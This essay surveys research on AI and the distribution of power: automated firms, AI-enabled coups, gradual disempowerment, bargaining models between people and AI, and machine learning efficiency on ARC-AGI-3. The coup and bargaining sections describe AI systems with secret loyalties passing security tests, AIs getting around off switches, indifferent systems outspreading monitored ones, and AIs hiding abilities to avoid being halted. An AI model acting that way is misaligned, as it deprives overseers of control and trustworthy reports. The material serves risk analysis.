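If Patel and LeCun are right, AI systems won't take power for themselves, but their abilities will still be very valuable, and Grace expects their owners to benefit. Most people turn their abilities into influence by selling their work, but AI systems presumably won't need wages to motivate them. The money from their work would go to their owners, so the systems would have no savings to build influence with.

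Patel expects automated firms to be the main winners, outcompeting everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", largely because he thinks groups gain more from intelligence than individuals do. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but a country with many people like him built a global empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ correlates only modestly with a person's income but strongly with how well a country does, because smarter societies save and cooperate more. The national correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, since rich countries also have better schools and healthier children, which raise test scores.

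In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel considers companies in which every worker and manager is an AI. Their advantages would have "nothing to do with raw IQ". A human firm that wants a second excellent manager has to find one and train her for years, whereas an automated firm could copy the one it has. It could also merge what different copies have learned, or distil that knowledge by training a smaller, cheaper system to imitate a larger one. Patel is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

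Some of his readers reply that this undermines his contrast between a group of AIs and a single AI that outthinks everyone, because one AI that can copy itself and share its memories is already a group. The reply also matters for Grace's argument about scale. She notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann shouldn't be expected to finish such a project in an afternoon, but a hundred thousand copies of it might.

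Software can run as many copies, limited mainly by the cost of computers. Whether the copies would work together for an aim of their own depends on how such systems behave. Grace stresses that what matters is how much of their total work goes towards gaining power. If a million copies spend all their time on their owners' business, they make the owners powerful.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Patel and the economist Philip Trammell consider how far this could go (Trammell and Patel, 2025). They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when capital and labour needed each other. Hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them, and extra hammers make each hand more valuable, so growing wealth also raised wages. Once machines can do all the work,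 this no longer limits inequality. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, and one earns 7% a year while the other earns 5%. If they reinvest everything, the first will be about 6.6 times as rich after a century. A poorer family can make up some of the difference today by working, but it couldn't if nobody needed its labour.

Trammell and Patel conclude that full automation will probably lead to ever-increasing inequality favouring the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, examines their claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a progressive worldwide tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He notes that the argument mixes how easily machines can replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. The forecast therefore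 depends on much more than the ability of AI systems. Wealth also depends on authority, because owners keep their property only as long as a state protects it, and a state can tax it.

### Rulers who need fewer people

A government is harder to tax or overrule than a company, but even dictators depend on other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak a plan or carry it out badly. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check, even in established democracies. Political or military leaders might replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. The head of an AI company might build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few officials might keep the systems best at strategy, hacking and weapons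 design for themselves.

The first route turns Patel's account of power against its comforting conclusion. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, each has a 5% chance of refusing, and a single refusal is enough to expose the plot. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

If 100 copies of one AI system replaced the officers, the copies would probably all obey or all refuse. If the system had the same 5% chance of refusing, the plot would have a 95% chance of getting past this stage. The calculation exaggerates how safe countries are today, because real officers watch what the others do and don't decide independently. But it shows why replacing many people with one system matters, even if the system is no more capable than they were. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy the AI for critical systems from several independent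 suppliers, which would bring back some of the separate chances of refusal.

The report's evidence that such a coup could succeed is mostly reasoning about what future systems could do. The part about people is better supported, because rulers have long looked for troops who would obey only them. According to a comment on the report, such a coup would also make it much easier for an AI system with its own aims to take over. The plotters would have to trust the system to seize power for them, and they couldn't easily use people to control it while it did so.

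## The case that people lose power by becoming dependent

Some researchers think people could lose power to AI systems without anybody trying to take it. People would hand over one decision after another, each time for a good reason, and later find they couldn't take the decisions back.

Even if the system always obeyed, the tax office could reach that point by letting it choose which files to open, then letting it set penalties, while not replacing inspectors as they retire.

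### Handing over decisions

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* has five steps. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions. People will therefore give them most of the decisions in which competence matters. The systems will be able to take over decisions that nobody gave them, by manipulating the situation. If AI systems make most decisions, people lose control of the future. A future that people don't control will be bad by human standards.

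The third step is close to the kind of takeover Bostrom described, but the argument holds without it if people hand over enough by choice. The argument doesn't strictly depend on an intelligence gap either, because AI Impacts counts cheapness and speed as forms of superiority alongside quality of thought. A tax office might prefer a system that judges each file slightly less well than an inspector would but can read all of them. Still, a wide intelligence gap would make many more decisions worth handing over.

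The fourth step is the most doubtful. The main objection, from AI Impacts, is that owning far superior software doesn't generally cost people their power, even when the software makes many "decisions" for them. A driver who follows a satnav's directions still chooses the destination. People can let software decide how to reach their goals and still control those goals, as long as they can tell whether they are getting what they want and can change the system if they aren't.

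The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, gives the example of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He has no adult allies, and he can't tell from interviews, work trials or references which candidates have his interests at heart and which only seem reasonable. Owning the company is little use to him if he can't judge what the manager does with it. Clients of doctors and lawyers face a milder version of this problem, and they can at least get a second opinion.

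Delegation is most dangerous where results are hard to check. A driver notices at once if the satnav has brought her to the wrong town, but a boy might not notice for years that his manager is robbing him. A wider intelligence gap probably makes more results hard to check.

### Taking them back

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how such delegation could become irreversible. Once firms run at the speed of AI systems, they need more AI just to keep up. At first the systems write emails, and later they manage supply chains that no person could follow. People lose the skills they would need to take over again. Armed forces have the same problem, since a government that removed AI from its defences would be militarily weaker than its rivals. The paper compares the result to a power grid, which a country can't switch off without immense harm.

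Suppose that in the first year, the tax office could switch the system off and go back to using only inspectors, at a cost of $1 million in missed fraud. Ten years later the inspectors are gone, and switching it off would cost $10 billion in uncollected tax. The office has a financial reason to tolerate any fault that costs less than switching the system off. That limit is now 10,000 times higher, although the system has made no threats and may be no more capable than before.

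The office could limit the cost by keeping some inspectors and having them practise without the system. It would have to pay for this every year, to guard against something that might never happen, and a firm that did the same could lose business to one that didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect markets to favour firms that control their AI well, because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Both effects seem real. Competition gives a firm a reason to fix faults that it soon has to pay for, but a gradual loss of skill costs it nothing until it needs the skill. Hendrycks and colleagues give no figures for how fast this would happen, though researchers can measure whether people who use AI lose skills.

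### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from single organisations to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't work without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

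A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. According to Kulveit and colleagues, governments built schools and extended the vote partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and police the streets with machines. Citizens might still vote, but the government would lose much less by ignoring them.

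The economy also depends on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. Culture has depended on people too. A harmful ideology needs living believers, and communities badly damaged by one have tended to lose out to others. This has limited how harmful ideologies can become, but the limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves.

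The closest thing to a test is the *rentier state*, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and needs its citizens' taxes less. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such states can be more independent of their citizens. This supports the argument, but many of these countries weren't democracies before they had oil. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. Established institutions may therefore outlast the need that helped produce them. Norway is only a partial test, though, because it still taxes its workers and can't manage without them.

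Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people become richer but have much less say over what the economy does. For example, if people start with all the income, and their total income triples while the economy grows a hundredfold, their share falls to 3%. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Rising living standards could hide the first kind until people had too little influence to prevent the second.

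People could presumably foresee some of this and try to stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that a remedy in one area can weaken people in another. For example, a government could make up for lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for money at a time when the state needed them less. AI companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby against any remedy.

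Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes the loss of power worse, so society slides towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition. But people also act on what they expect. For example, customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of what AI might do could similarly lead to serious social conflict before the most capable systems arrive, and that conflict could change how people use AI.

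This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance and give reasons it might weaken. But neither they nor Jedlička show whether the pressure to delegate will be stronger than the resistance. The timing of the resistance probably matters a lot. A strike works while the employer needs the strikers, so people who object early have a better chance than people who wait until the harm is obvious.

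### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) set out a general theory of the link between power and dependence. He thought power belonged to the relation between two parties, because the same person may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another. He therefore criticised the habit of treating power as something a person simply has.

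In his theory, B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A can supply. It falls with how easily B can get the same thing elsewhere, counting the cost of the alternatives. A's power over B is the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. Emerson then sets the two equal:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A.

Emerson gives the example of two children who are each other's only playmates and take turns deciding what to play. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with the first but not the second. The first child now has an alternative and the second doesn't, so he expects the first to gradually start dominating without having become any cleverer or stronger, even if none of the children understands why.

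The theory's equation has no term for ability, so a more capable party gains power only if its ability makes others need it more or makes it need them less. An intelligence gap could do both, but either could also happen without a gap.

AI systems also depend on people. Today's systems need chips, electricity and data centres, and they would soon stop working if nobody ran the power stations or replaced broken equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium in the nuclear age, because governments can gain influence by controlling who gets them. They also think a state could disable a rival's AI project with cyberattacks or by striking its data centres. By Emerson's equation, people therefore have a great deal of power over AI systems for now, although a few governments and companies hold most of it.

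Companies also hold much of the power that comes from people's dependence on AI. If the tax office's system can't refuse to work, the office depends on the supplier, which can raise its prices or end the contract. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) applies Emerson's theory to AI services that remember years of conversations with a customer. If the customer disputes a refused loan, the provider can cite old conversations that the customer has no record of. The paper is theoretical and has no data, but its example shows why it matters who can withhold something. An AI system gains power of its own from people's dependence only if it can withhold its work for its own purposes.

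Kulveit and colleagues describe another possibility, in which people lose influence and nobody in particular gains it. Companies and governments might respond to incentives that none of them chose. Emerson's equation doesn't cover this case, because it applies only between two parties.

Emerson identified exactly four ways to make an unequal relation more equal. For the tax office and its supplier, they would be:

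- **Wanting less.** The office could decide to tolerate more fraud.
- **Finding alternatives.** It could keep its inspectors or buy a second system from someone else.
- **Becoming more valuable to the stronger side.** It could offer the supplier prestige as an official partner, which the supplier would then want to keep.
- **Removing the stronger side's alternatives.** All tax offices could bargain as one, so that the supplier had nobody else to sell to.

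He distinguished these from a change of values that makes giving in less painful but leaves the imbalance unchanged. Officials who came to believe that human judgement was worthless might stop minding their dependence on the system, but they would depend on it just as much.

### A bargaining model

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses game theory to ask when people would end up at least as well off as they were before AI. *Mutualism* is the biologists' word for a relationship that benefits both species. In the model, people and AI divide a fixed pool of resources. People get a share x, which is worth

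1 − e^(−s·x)

to them, where s is how many times more productive AI makes resources in human hands. Before AI, people had everything, so x and s were both 1. They are as well off as that whenever s·x = 1. If AI makes resources four times as productive, people need only a quarter of them.

Suppose the AI is indifferent to people and gives them resources only in return for what they contribute. Let θ (theta) be the fraction of its full productivity that it could reach without them. Working alone, it keeps all the resources but produces only θ of what it could. If it gives people a share x and they cooperate, it uses the remaining 1 − x at full productivity. It therefore gains from the deal only if

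1 − x > θ.

People gain only if they get more than a quarter, so both sides can benefit only if θ is below 75%. An AI that could achieve 60% alone would accept any deal that gave people less than 40%, but one that could achieve 90% alone would give them less than 10%, leaving them worse off than before AI. The 75% limit holds as long as sustaining human workers and institutions takes no more than a quarter of the resources. If it took 40%, the limit would be 60%.

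The AI's capability cancels out of this condition because greater capability raises its output by the same proportion with or without people's help. In the model, even an enormously capable AI could have good reason to pay people if it couldn't keep its factories running without them. A much less capable AI that needed nobody would have no such reason. The intelligence gap therefore affects whether a good deal is possible only if it makes the AI more independent.

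Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and conflict with an AI could leave people worse off than they were before the AI existed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people just enough to keep them working or just enough to stop them walking away, whichever was more. If 5% of the resources were enough for both, people would be at about 29% of their former level in the model's units. Of the 16,384 combinations of settings Mohseni tried, a good deal with an indifferent AI was possible in 62%, but the two sides reached one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities.

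People can also have leverage by threatening to impose losses. Let γ (gamma) be the fraction of its full output that the AI would lose if they fought it. Still supposing that sustaining human labour takes no more than a quarter, the AI will accept a deal that leaves people better off than before only if

(1 − θ) + γ > 1/s.

Once the AI is fully independent, θ is 1 and the first term disappears. People must then be able to impose a loss of more than 25% of the AI's output. Mohseni doesn't count this as mutualism, because the AI would do better if there were no people.

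If people have neither kind of leverage, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. In the model, care is the weight that the AI gives to people's welfare rather than to its own goal. The AI gives up more by leaving people a quarter of the resources as it becomes more capable of using that quarter itself. To leave it to them, the AI must give their welfare a weight of at least 80% when its capability is 10 in the model's units, and at least 97.5% when its capability is 100. These numbers depend on the choice of units, so only the trend means much. The trend also depends on the AI's goals being insatiable, so that the value of extra resources to the AI keeps growing without limit compared with their value to people. Mohseni agrees with Hinton that people would end up relying on the AI's care.

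### What the model proves and what it assumes

The 75% and 25% limits follow from the way the model defines each side's payoff. But the model simply assumes, as Mohseni acknowledges, that leverage falls as capability rises, and the conclusion that mutual benefit won't last depends on that assumption.

The assumption is partly that AI needs people less as it becomes more capable. It would stop needing them entirely only if it could do all human work, including through robots that could build and maintain everything computers rely on. This may happen, but AI could be better than people at science and strategy for years before anybody built enough robots to replace miners and electricians. New kinds of work for people might also keep appearing, and Mohseni accepts that people could then remain useful to AI.

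The other part is that the harm people can do to an AI shrinks relative to what it produces. If people can destroy at most $1 trillion of output a year, that is half of $2 trillion but only 5% of $20 trillion. It drops below the 25% limit once output passes $4 trillion. But the harm people can do may not be a fixed sum. A working off switch stops all output, however large, so greater capability alone doesn't make the switch less effective. It might become less effective if the AI finds a way around it, or if society depends on the AI so heavily that nobody dares to turn it off.

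Mohseni also assumes that as AI improves, people lose more from conflict and the AI's bargaining power increases. For most of the results, Mohseni treats humanity as a single party, which probably makes its position look stronger than it would be. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each is no better off than it would be without a deal. This resembles Emerson's point about alternatives, and the remedy is also the same, which is for the groups to sell jointly so that they can't undercut one another.

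In one example, 5% of the population controls the AI's supplies. This elite stays better off than before, even if the AI is indifferent to them, until the AI can achieve 92% of its full productivity alone. At 50%, everyone else already needs the AI to care about them a great deal to stay better off. The groups differ because Mohseni chose to give everyone else less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If they had the same bargaining power as the elite and no more to lose, they wouldn't need the AI to care about them at 50% either.

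Even an AI population that starts out caring about people may not stay that way. Suppose caring systems leave a quarter of their resources to people, while indifferent ones keep everything and use it to spread. If monitors catch half of the indifferent systems and confiscate 40% of what they have, the expected penalty is 20%. That is less than the extra 25% they keep by not caring, so they replace the caring systems over time. This assumes systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Today developers decide which systems to copy, and retiring one would count as a penalty in this model.

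People who foresaw this might halt AI development while they still could, even if continuing would have benefited both them and the AI. An AI could avoid being halted by promising to treat people well later, but it might be able to break that promise once it was stronger. Mohseni therefore recommends building ways to hold AI to such promises while people still have leverage. Halting an AI purely because it is too capable also gives every capable system a reason to hide its abilities.

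### The hope of lasting mutual benefit

Mohseni discusses several others who expect people and AI to go on needing each other, or who think law can protect people if they don't. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that there may still be well-paid jobs for most people even if AI is better at every task, because computing is limited. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either drug research worth $1,000 or ten tax returns. Each return then costs $100 in lost research. A person who takes an hour to do one return is ten times slower but can still earn almost $100 an hour, because their work frees computing for research.

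Economists call this *comparative advantage*, and it depends on computing staying scarce. If firms could buy unlimited computing for $5 an hour, a return would cost 50 cents and nobody would pay a person more than that. Smith himself makes an exception for the case where people can turn energy into computing, since it might then be profitable to starve humans to make more AI. Mohseni adds that comparative advantage shows only that people contribute something. To stay as well off as before, they have to contribute more than the share of resources they need.

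The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues for AI that complements people instead of replacing them, because people then "remain indispensable for value creation" and keep their bargaining power, in politics as well as at work. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar view of why institutions serve people, but Brynjolfsson adds that if developers can choose which kind of AI to build, people needn't wait to see whether they become unnecessary. However, a firm may make more money by replacing its workers, even if everyone would lose influence when all firms did the same.

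Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks people have a lasting advantage because they care about other people. A patient might well prefer a human nurse to a better machine. Such preferences would help people earn money from one another, but they wouldn't give an indifferent AI any reason to leave people the resources they live on.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property. People and AI could then trade repeatedly, and each side would have something to lose by cheating. Suppose an AI could gain $5 million by breaking a contract, but would then lose a trading relationship worth $1 million a year. It would do better to keep its word if it expected the trade to last 20 years and didn't mind waiting for the money, but not if people would soon have nothing left to sell. Salib and Goldstein set aside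 the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans", so their proposal applies mainly to the period before such systems exist.

The economist Robin Hanson hopes for a law that all parties accept, under which people could live on income from what they own. Pensioners already do this, which shows that a group can keep its wealth after it stops working. But pensioners can vote, and the workers who support them expect to retire one day. AI systems would not expect to retire. Mohseni objects that somebody has to enforce the law. If the enforcers are AI systems, people depend on how much those systems care about them.

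Another hope is that sustaining people will take so few resources that an AI has little reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that this could work if the AI's goals are limited, or if it can get everything it wants without taking what people have. The model partly supports the idea that growth would help. If AI made resources a thousand times as productive instead of four times, people would need only 0.1% of them. As long as sustaining human labour took no more than that, an indifferent AI could still have reason to trade with people until it could achieve 99.9% of its full output alone. But people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

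## Where machines learn faster than people, and where they learn more slowly

An AI system can learn by training, by reading material during a task, and by keeping notes. Training makes lasting changes to the system's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Reading changes its behaviour only for that task. Notes can last longer, but they help only if the system finds and rereads them. Machines may therefore learn faster than people in one of these ways and more slowly in another.

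### Training, context and notes

A new neural network can't do anything useful. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, explains how training changes that. The network makes a guess, and the training program compares the guess with the right answer and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In a simple version, each weight w changes by the rule

new w = old w − η × (∂E/∂w),

where E is the size of the error, ∂E/∂w is how steeply the error rises as w rises, and η (eta) is a small number that sets the size of the step. A language model guesses the next piece of a text, so the text itself supplies the right answers. Rothschild argues that image generators and game-playing programs learn in much the same way, although developers have to do more work to produce the right answers for them.

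The steps are small because a large one could undo what the network learned from earlier examples. But small steps also mean the network learns very little from a single example.

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but the model can still use what it has just read. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes how this works in transformers, the design most language models use. For each piece of text, the model stores a *key*, which works like a label, and a *value*, which holds the content. It compares the current piece with all the keys and averages the values, counting the best matches most. If a user shows it three dates in an unusual format, it can write a fourth in the same format because the examples are in this temporary store. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

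The store grows with the text, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length requires about four times as many comparisons. Developers therefore set a maximum length, the *context window*, and the model cannot use text outside it.

Notes are a way around this limit. The tax office's system could end each day by writing a page about new kinds of fraud and start the next day by reading it. Other copies could read it too. But a page holds much less than a day's work, and the system may leave out something that turns out to matter.

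### Six advantages of being digital

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with computing power. Digital systems can take in and put out information faster, and current language models can read several books in seconds. They can think faster, either on a quicker computer or by following many lines of thought at once. They can hold more in working memory and memorise large parts of the internet. They can move to another computer, so what they have learned outlasts the machine they run on. They can also be copied exactly and share experience.

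The advantage in memory is less clear than the others. Olin-Ammentorp (2025) estimates in *More than MACs* that the brain can store 59 to 590 terabytes, based on its number of connections. That is roughly 200 to 2,000 times what the largest of the 170 AI chips and systems in his survey can hold. But a data centre can link thousands of chips, and a computer can recall a text word for word far better than a person.

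Fast input may also be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep models of the world partly because they can take in and communicate so little at a time. A machine without that limit may have less need to work out the general rule behind what it sees. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human writing seems to pass on human abstractions to some degree, but they don't know whether it passes them on well enough.

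Being able to copy an AI system matters most for learning. When a tax inspector retires, she takes most of what she knows with her, and her replacement needs years to learn it. A company can copy an AI system exactly, including everything in its memory, so it has to pay for the learning only once. It could train one copy on a new tax code and run 10,000 copies that afternoon. When the work ran out, it could pause most of them without losing anything.

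Copies of an AI system can also learn from one another. They can exchange recordings of what they have seen and done, and replay them as often as they need to. Identical copies can even combine the changes to their weights.

Hinton has argued since 2023 that the ability of a model's copies to share what they learn is a major reason to expect digital systems to overtake people. Thousands of copies can each read a different part of the internet and work out how to change their weights. If they average the changes and all apply the result, each copy benefits from what every other copy has read. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so they have to explain what they know in words.

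Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two identical copies of a model. Training on one text would raise it by 0.04 in the first copy, and training on another would raise it by 0.02 in the second. Both copies instead raise it by the average, 0.03, to 0.53. Each has now learned a little from text it has never read. This wouldn't work if the copies had become too different, because the same weight might then serve a different function in each.

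People convey around ten bits of information a second in speech, according to Olin-Ammentorp. A fairly small model with 10 billion weights of eight bits each contains 80 billion bits. Reading them out at that rate would take about 250 years, while a computer can copy them in seconds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because a good teacher passes on only the few things that a pupil needs.

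Genewein and colleagues warn that a learner that only watches someone else's decisions can miss what caused the results. Suppose recordings show that inspectors found fraud in most of the restaurants they audited. If the inspectors chose those restaurants after tip-offs that aren't in the recordings, a system that learns from them may wrongly conclude that most restaurants commit fraud. To find out how common fraud is, the system would have to choose some of the restaurants itself.

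The merging that Hinton describes also happens mainly during training. Copies in use usually have fixed weights, so if one copy finds a better way to do a customer's accounts, the others don't automatically learn it. The company would have to save a record of the work and train on it, or let the other copies read the first one's notes.

### When more copies help

Suppose a person needs 1,000 trials to learn a skill and can make one an hour. She needs 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. An AI system learns less from each trial and needs 100,000, but it has 10,000 copies that each make ten an hour. Together they make 100,000 trials in the first hour, so the system needs

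100,000 / (10,000 × 10) = 1 hour.

The system is 100 times worse than the person in sample efficiency and 1,000 times better in learning speed.

If each trial takes a month and the learner must see the result before choosing the next trial, the person needs 1,000 months, or about 83 years. The system needs 100,000 months, or more than 8,000 years, because its copies can't run trials in parallel. It is now 100 times slower than the person because it needs 100 times as many trials. Thinking faster doesn't help much either, since nearly all the time is spent waiting for results.

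Many skills fall somewhere between these cases. If learning takes R rounds that have to follow one another, and each round takes D to give a result, then no number of copies can finish in less than

R × D.

A system that could divide its 100,000 trials into ten rounds of 10,000 would need ten months, and 10,000 separate cases to try things on in each round. The tax office's system might get that many cases if it were learning which returns to audit and the office had enough inspectors. It couldn't if it were learning how a national tax reform affects growth, because a country has only one economy.

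A system can avoid the wait if it can practise in a simulation. Genewein and colleagues expect that AI systems could quickly simulate many lifetimes of experience and use it to train a specialist. This works well for Go because the simulated game has exactly the same rules as the real one. But a simulated economy is only as accurate as the theory behind it, and a system that practised in an inaccurate one would quickly learn strategies that fail in the real economy.

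Hinton thinks that language models can also generate much of what they need to learn from. Lichtenberg reports that at a conference in May 2026, Hinton said a model can reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another. The contradiction shows that something is wrong, so the model can learn from it without any new data. Hinton compared this to the Go program AlphaGo, which at first imitated experts and became far better than them once it made its own training data. The method is most convincing for mathematics, where the model can check each step. Elsewhere, a contradiction shows that at least one belief is false but not which one, and the model may need evidence from the world to find out.

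### How much data and energy learning takes

Rothschild notes that AI systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters. Olin-Ammentorp gives the typical speed of conversation as 200 words a minute. A child who heard speech at that speed for eight hours every day would hear about 35 million words a year and would need more than 28,000 years to hear a trillion. Developers train large language models on several trillion words.

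By this measure, people are at least thousands of times more efficient with language. But the measure leaves out much of what the child starts with and takes in. Evolution shaped her brain over hundreds of millions of years, and she also learns by looking, touching and moving. For this reason, Chollet's definition of intelligence divides by prior knowledge as well as experience, but nobody knows how to count what evolution has supplied. The measure also leaves out how broadly the model learns. Its trillions of words teach it about law, chemistry and dozens of languages, more than any child learns.

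The energy figures show a similar difference. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that the whole human body, at 100 watts, uses about 22 million watt-hours over 25 years, about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion weights. The largest training runs in his comparison take billions of watt-hours.

But a trained model can have many copies. Suppose training takes a billion watt-hours, as much as the bodies of 46 people use in their first 25 years. If a million copies are then used, the training took 1,000 watt-hours per copy, or as much as a person's body uses in ten hours. A million people would each have to learn separately. So although a single AI learner uses much more energy than a single person, a large population of AI copies may take much less energy to train than the same number of people.

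Models can even use less energy than people once they are at work. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at 200 words a minute comes to six joules a word. Olin-Ammentorp finds that language models on standard chips use less than that. They manage it because a chip handles many requests at once and spreads the cost of loading the model across them. With b requests at a time, the energy per word is roughly

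m + k/b,

where m is the cost of working on one word and k is the cost of loading the weights. A model that serves one user has to bear the whole of k. A brain has no such problem, and it can also use new information at once without a separate training phase.

### Learning games without instructions

How much text a model has read doesn't show how quickly it can learn something new afterwards. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 to test this with games that neither people nor models should have seen before (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*).

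Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The games rely on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity, and avoid letters, numbers and familiar symbols. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. Ten people tried each game, once each, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them solved every level. Its report that people solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

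The score for a level compares the number of actions the model takes, a, with a human baseline, h:

score = (h / a)²,

with a cap at slightly more than the human level. If the baseline is ten actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the last of five levels makes up a third of a game's score. At launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation later switched to roughly the median of those who completed the level, which is easier to match.

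Only moves in the game count as actions. A model loses no points for thinking between moves, however long it takes, so the test measures sample efficiency and ignores time, computation and money. It also ignores everything the model learned in training.

At first, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores in September, 62.7% and 99.9%.

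### Two scores for the same model

Astra got its two scores in two different test set-ups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both. In the Standard set-up, the model chooses notes to carry forward through the game, and only those notes survive from one move to the next. In the Provider Adapter set-up, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and the software condenses long histories so that the model can go on using them. These are some of Astra's scores at different levels of *reasoning effort*, the setting for how much the model thinks before each reply:

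| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did 34 percentage points better at its lowest setting, when its reasoning was kept from one move to the next, than at its highest setting when it wasn't. The model's weights were the same in both cases. On the runs Astra won in both set-ups, the Provider Adapter was also about 3.7 times faster and used about half as much text. Much of what had looked like slow learning was probably Astra forgetting what it had worked out a move earlier.

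OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the gain to retaining the reasoning of the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and condensing old context. The Decoder reports that Sol scored just 7.8% in the official test because the software discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI claimed that with the new settings Sol beat Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%. Tripling 7.8% gives only about 23%, so the threefold gain probably starts from a different score. ARC Prize replied that official scores use a standard approach, without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair.

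The Standard set-up is better for comparing different companies' models, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the people in San Francisco didn't have to forget their thoughts after every move. Some coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which is wrong because the two models ran in different set-ups. In the Standard set-up, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for a few months.

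Astra, run at maximum effort with its reasoning retained, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. In these games, a model now learns from less experience than a typical successful person does. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after models could finish the games.

It does so at a much higher price. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses, mostly for their time. It estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity.

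Other companies have since come close. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026. In November it added Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* can use results from either set-up, so the newer models may not have passed Astra's 62.7% under the same conditions.

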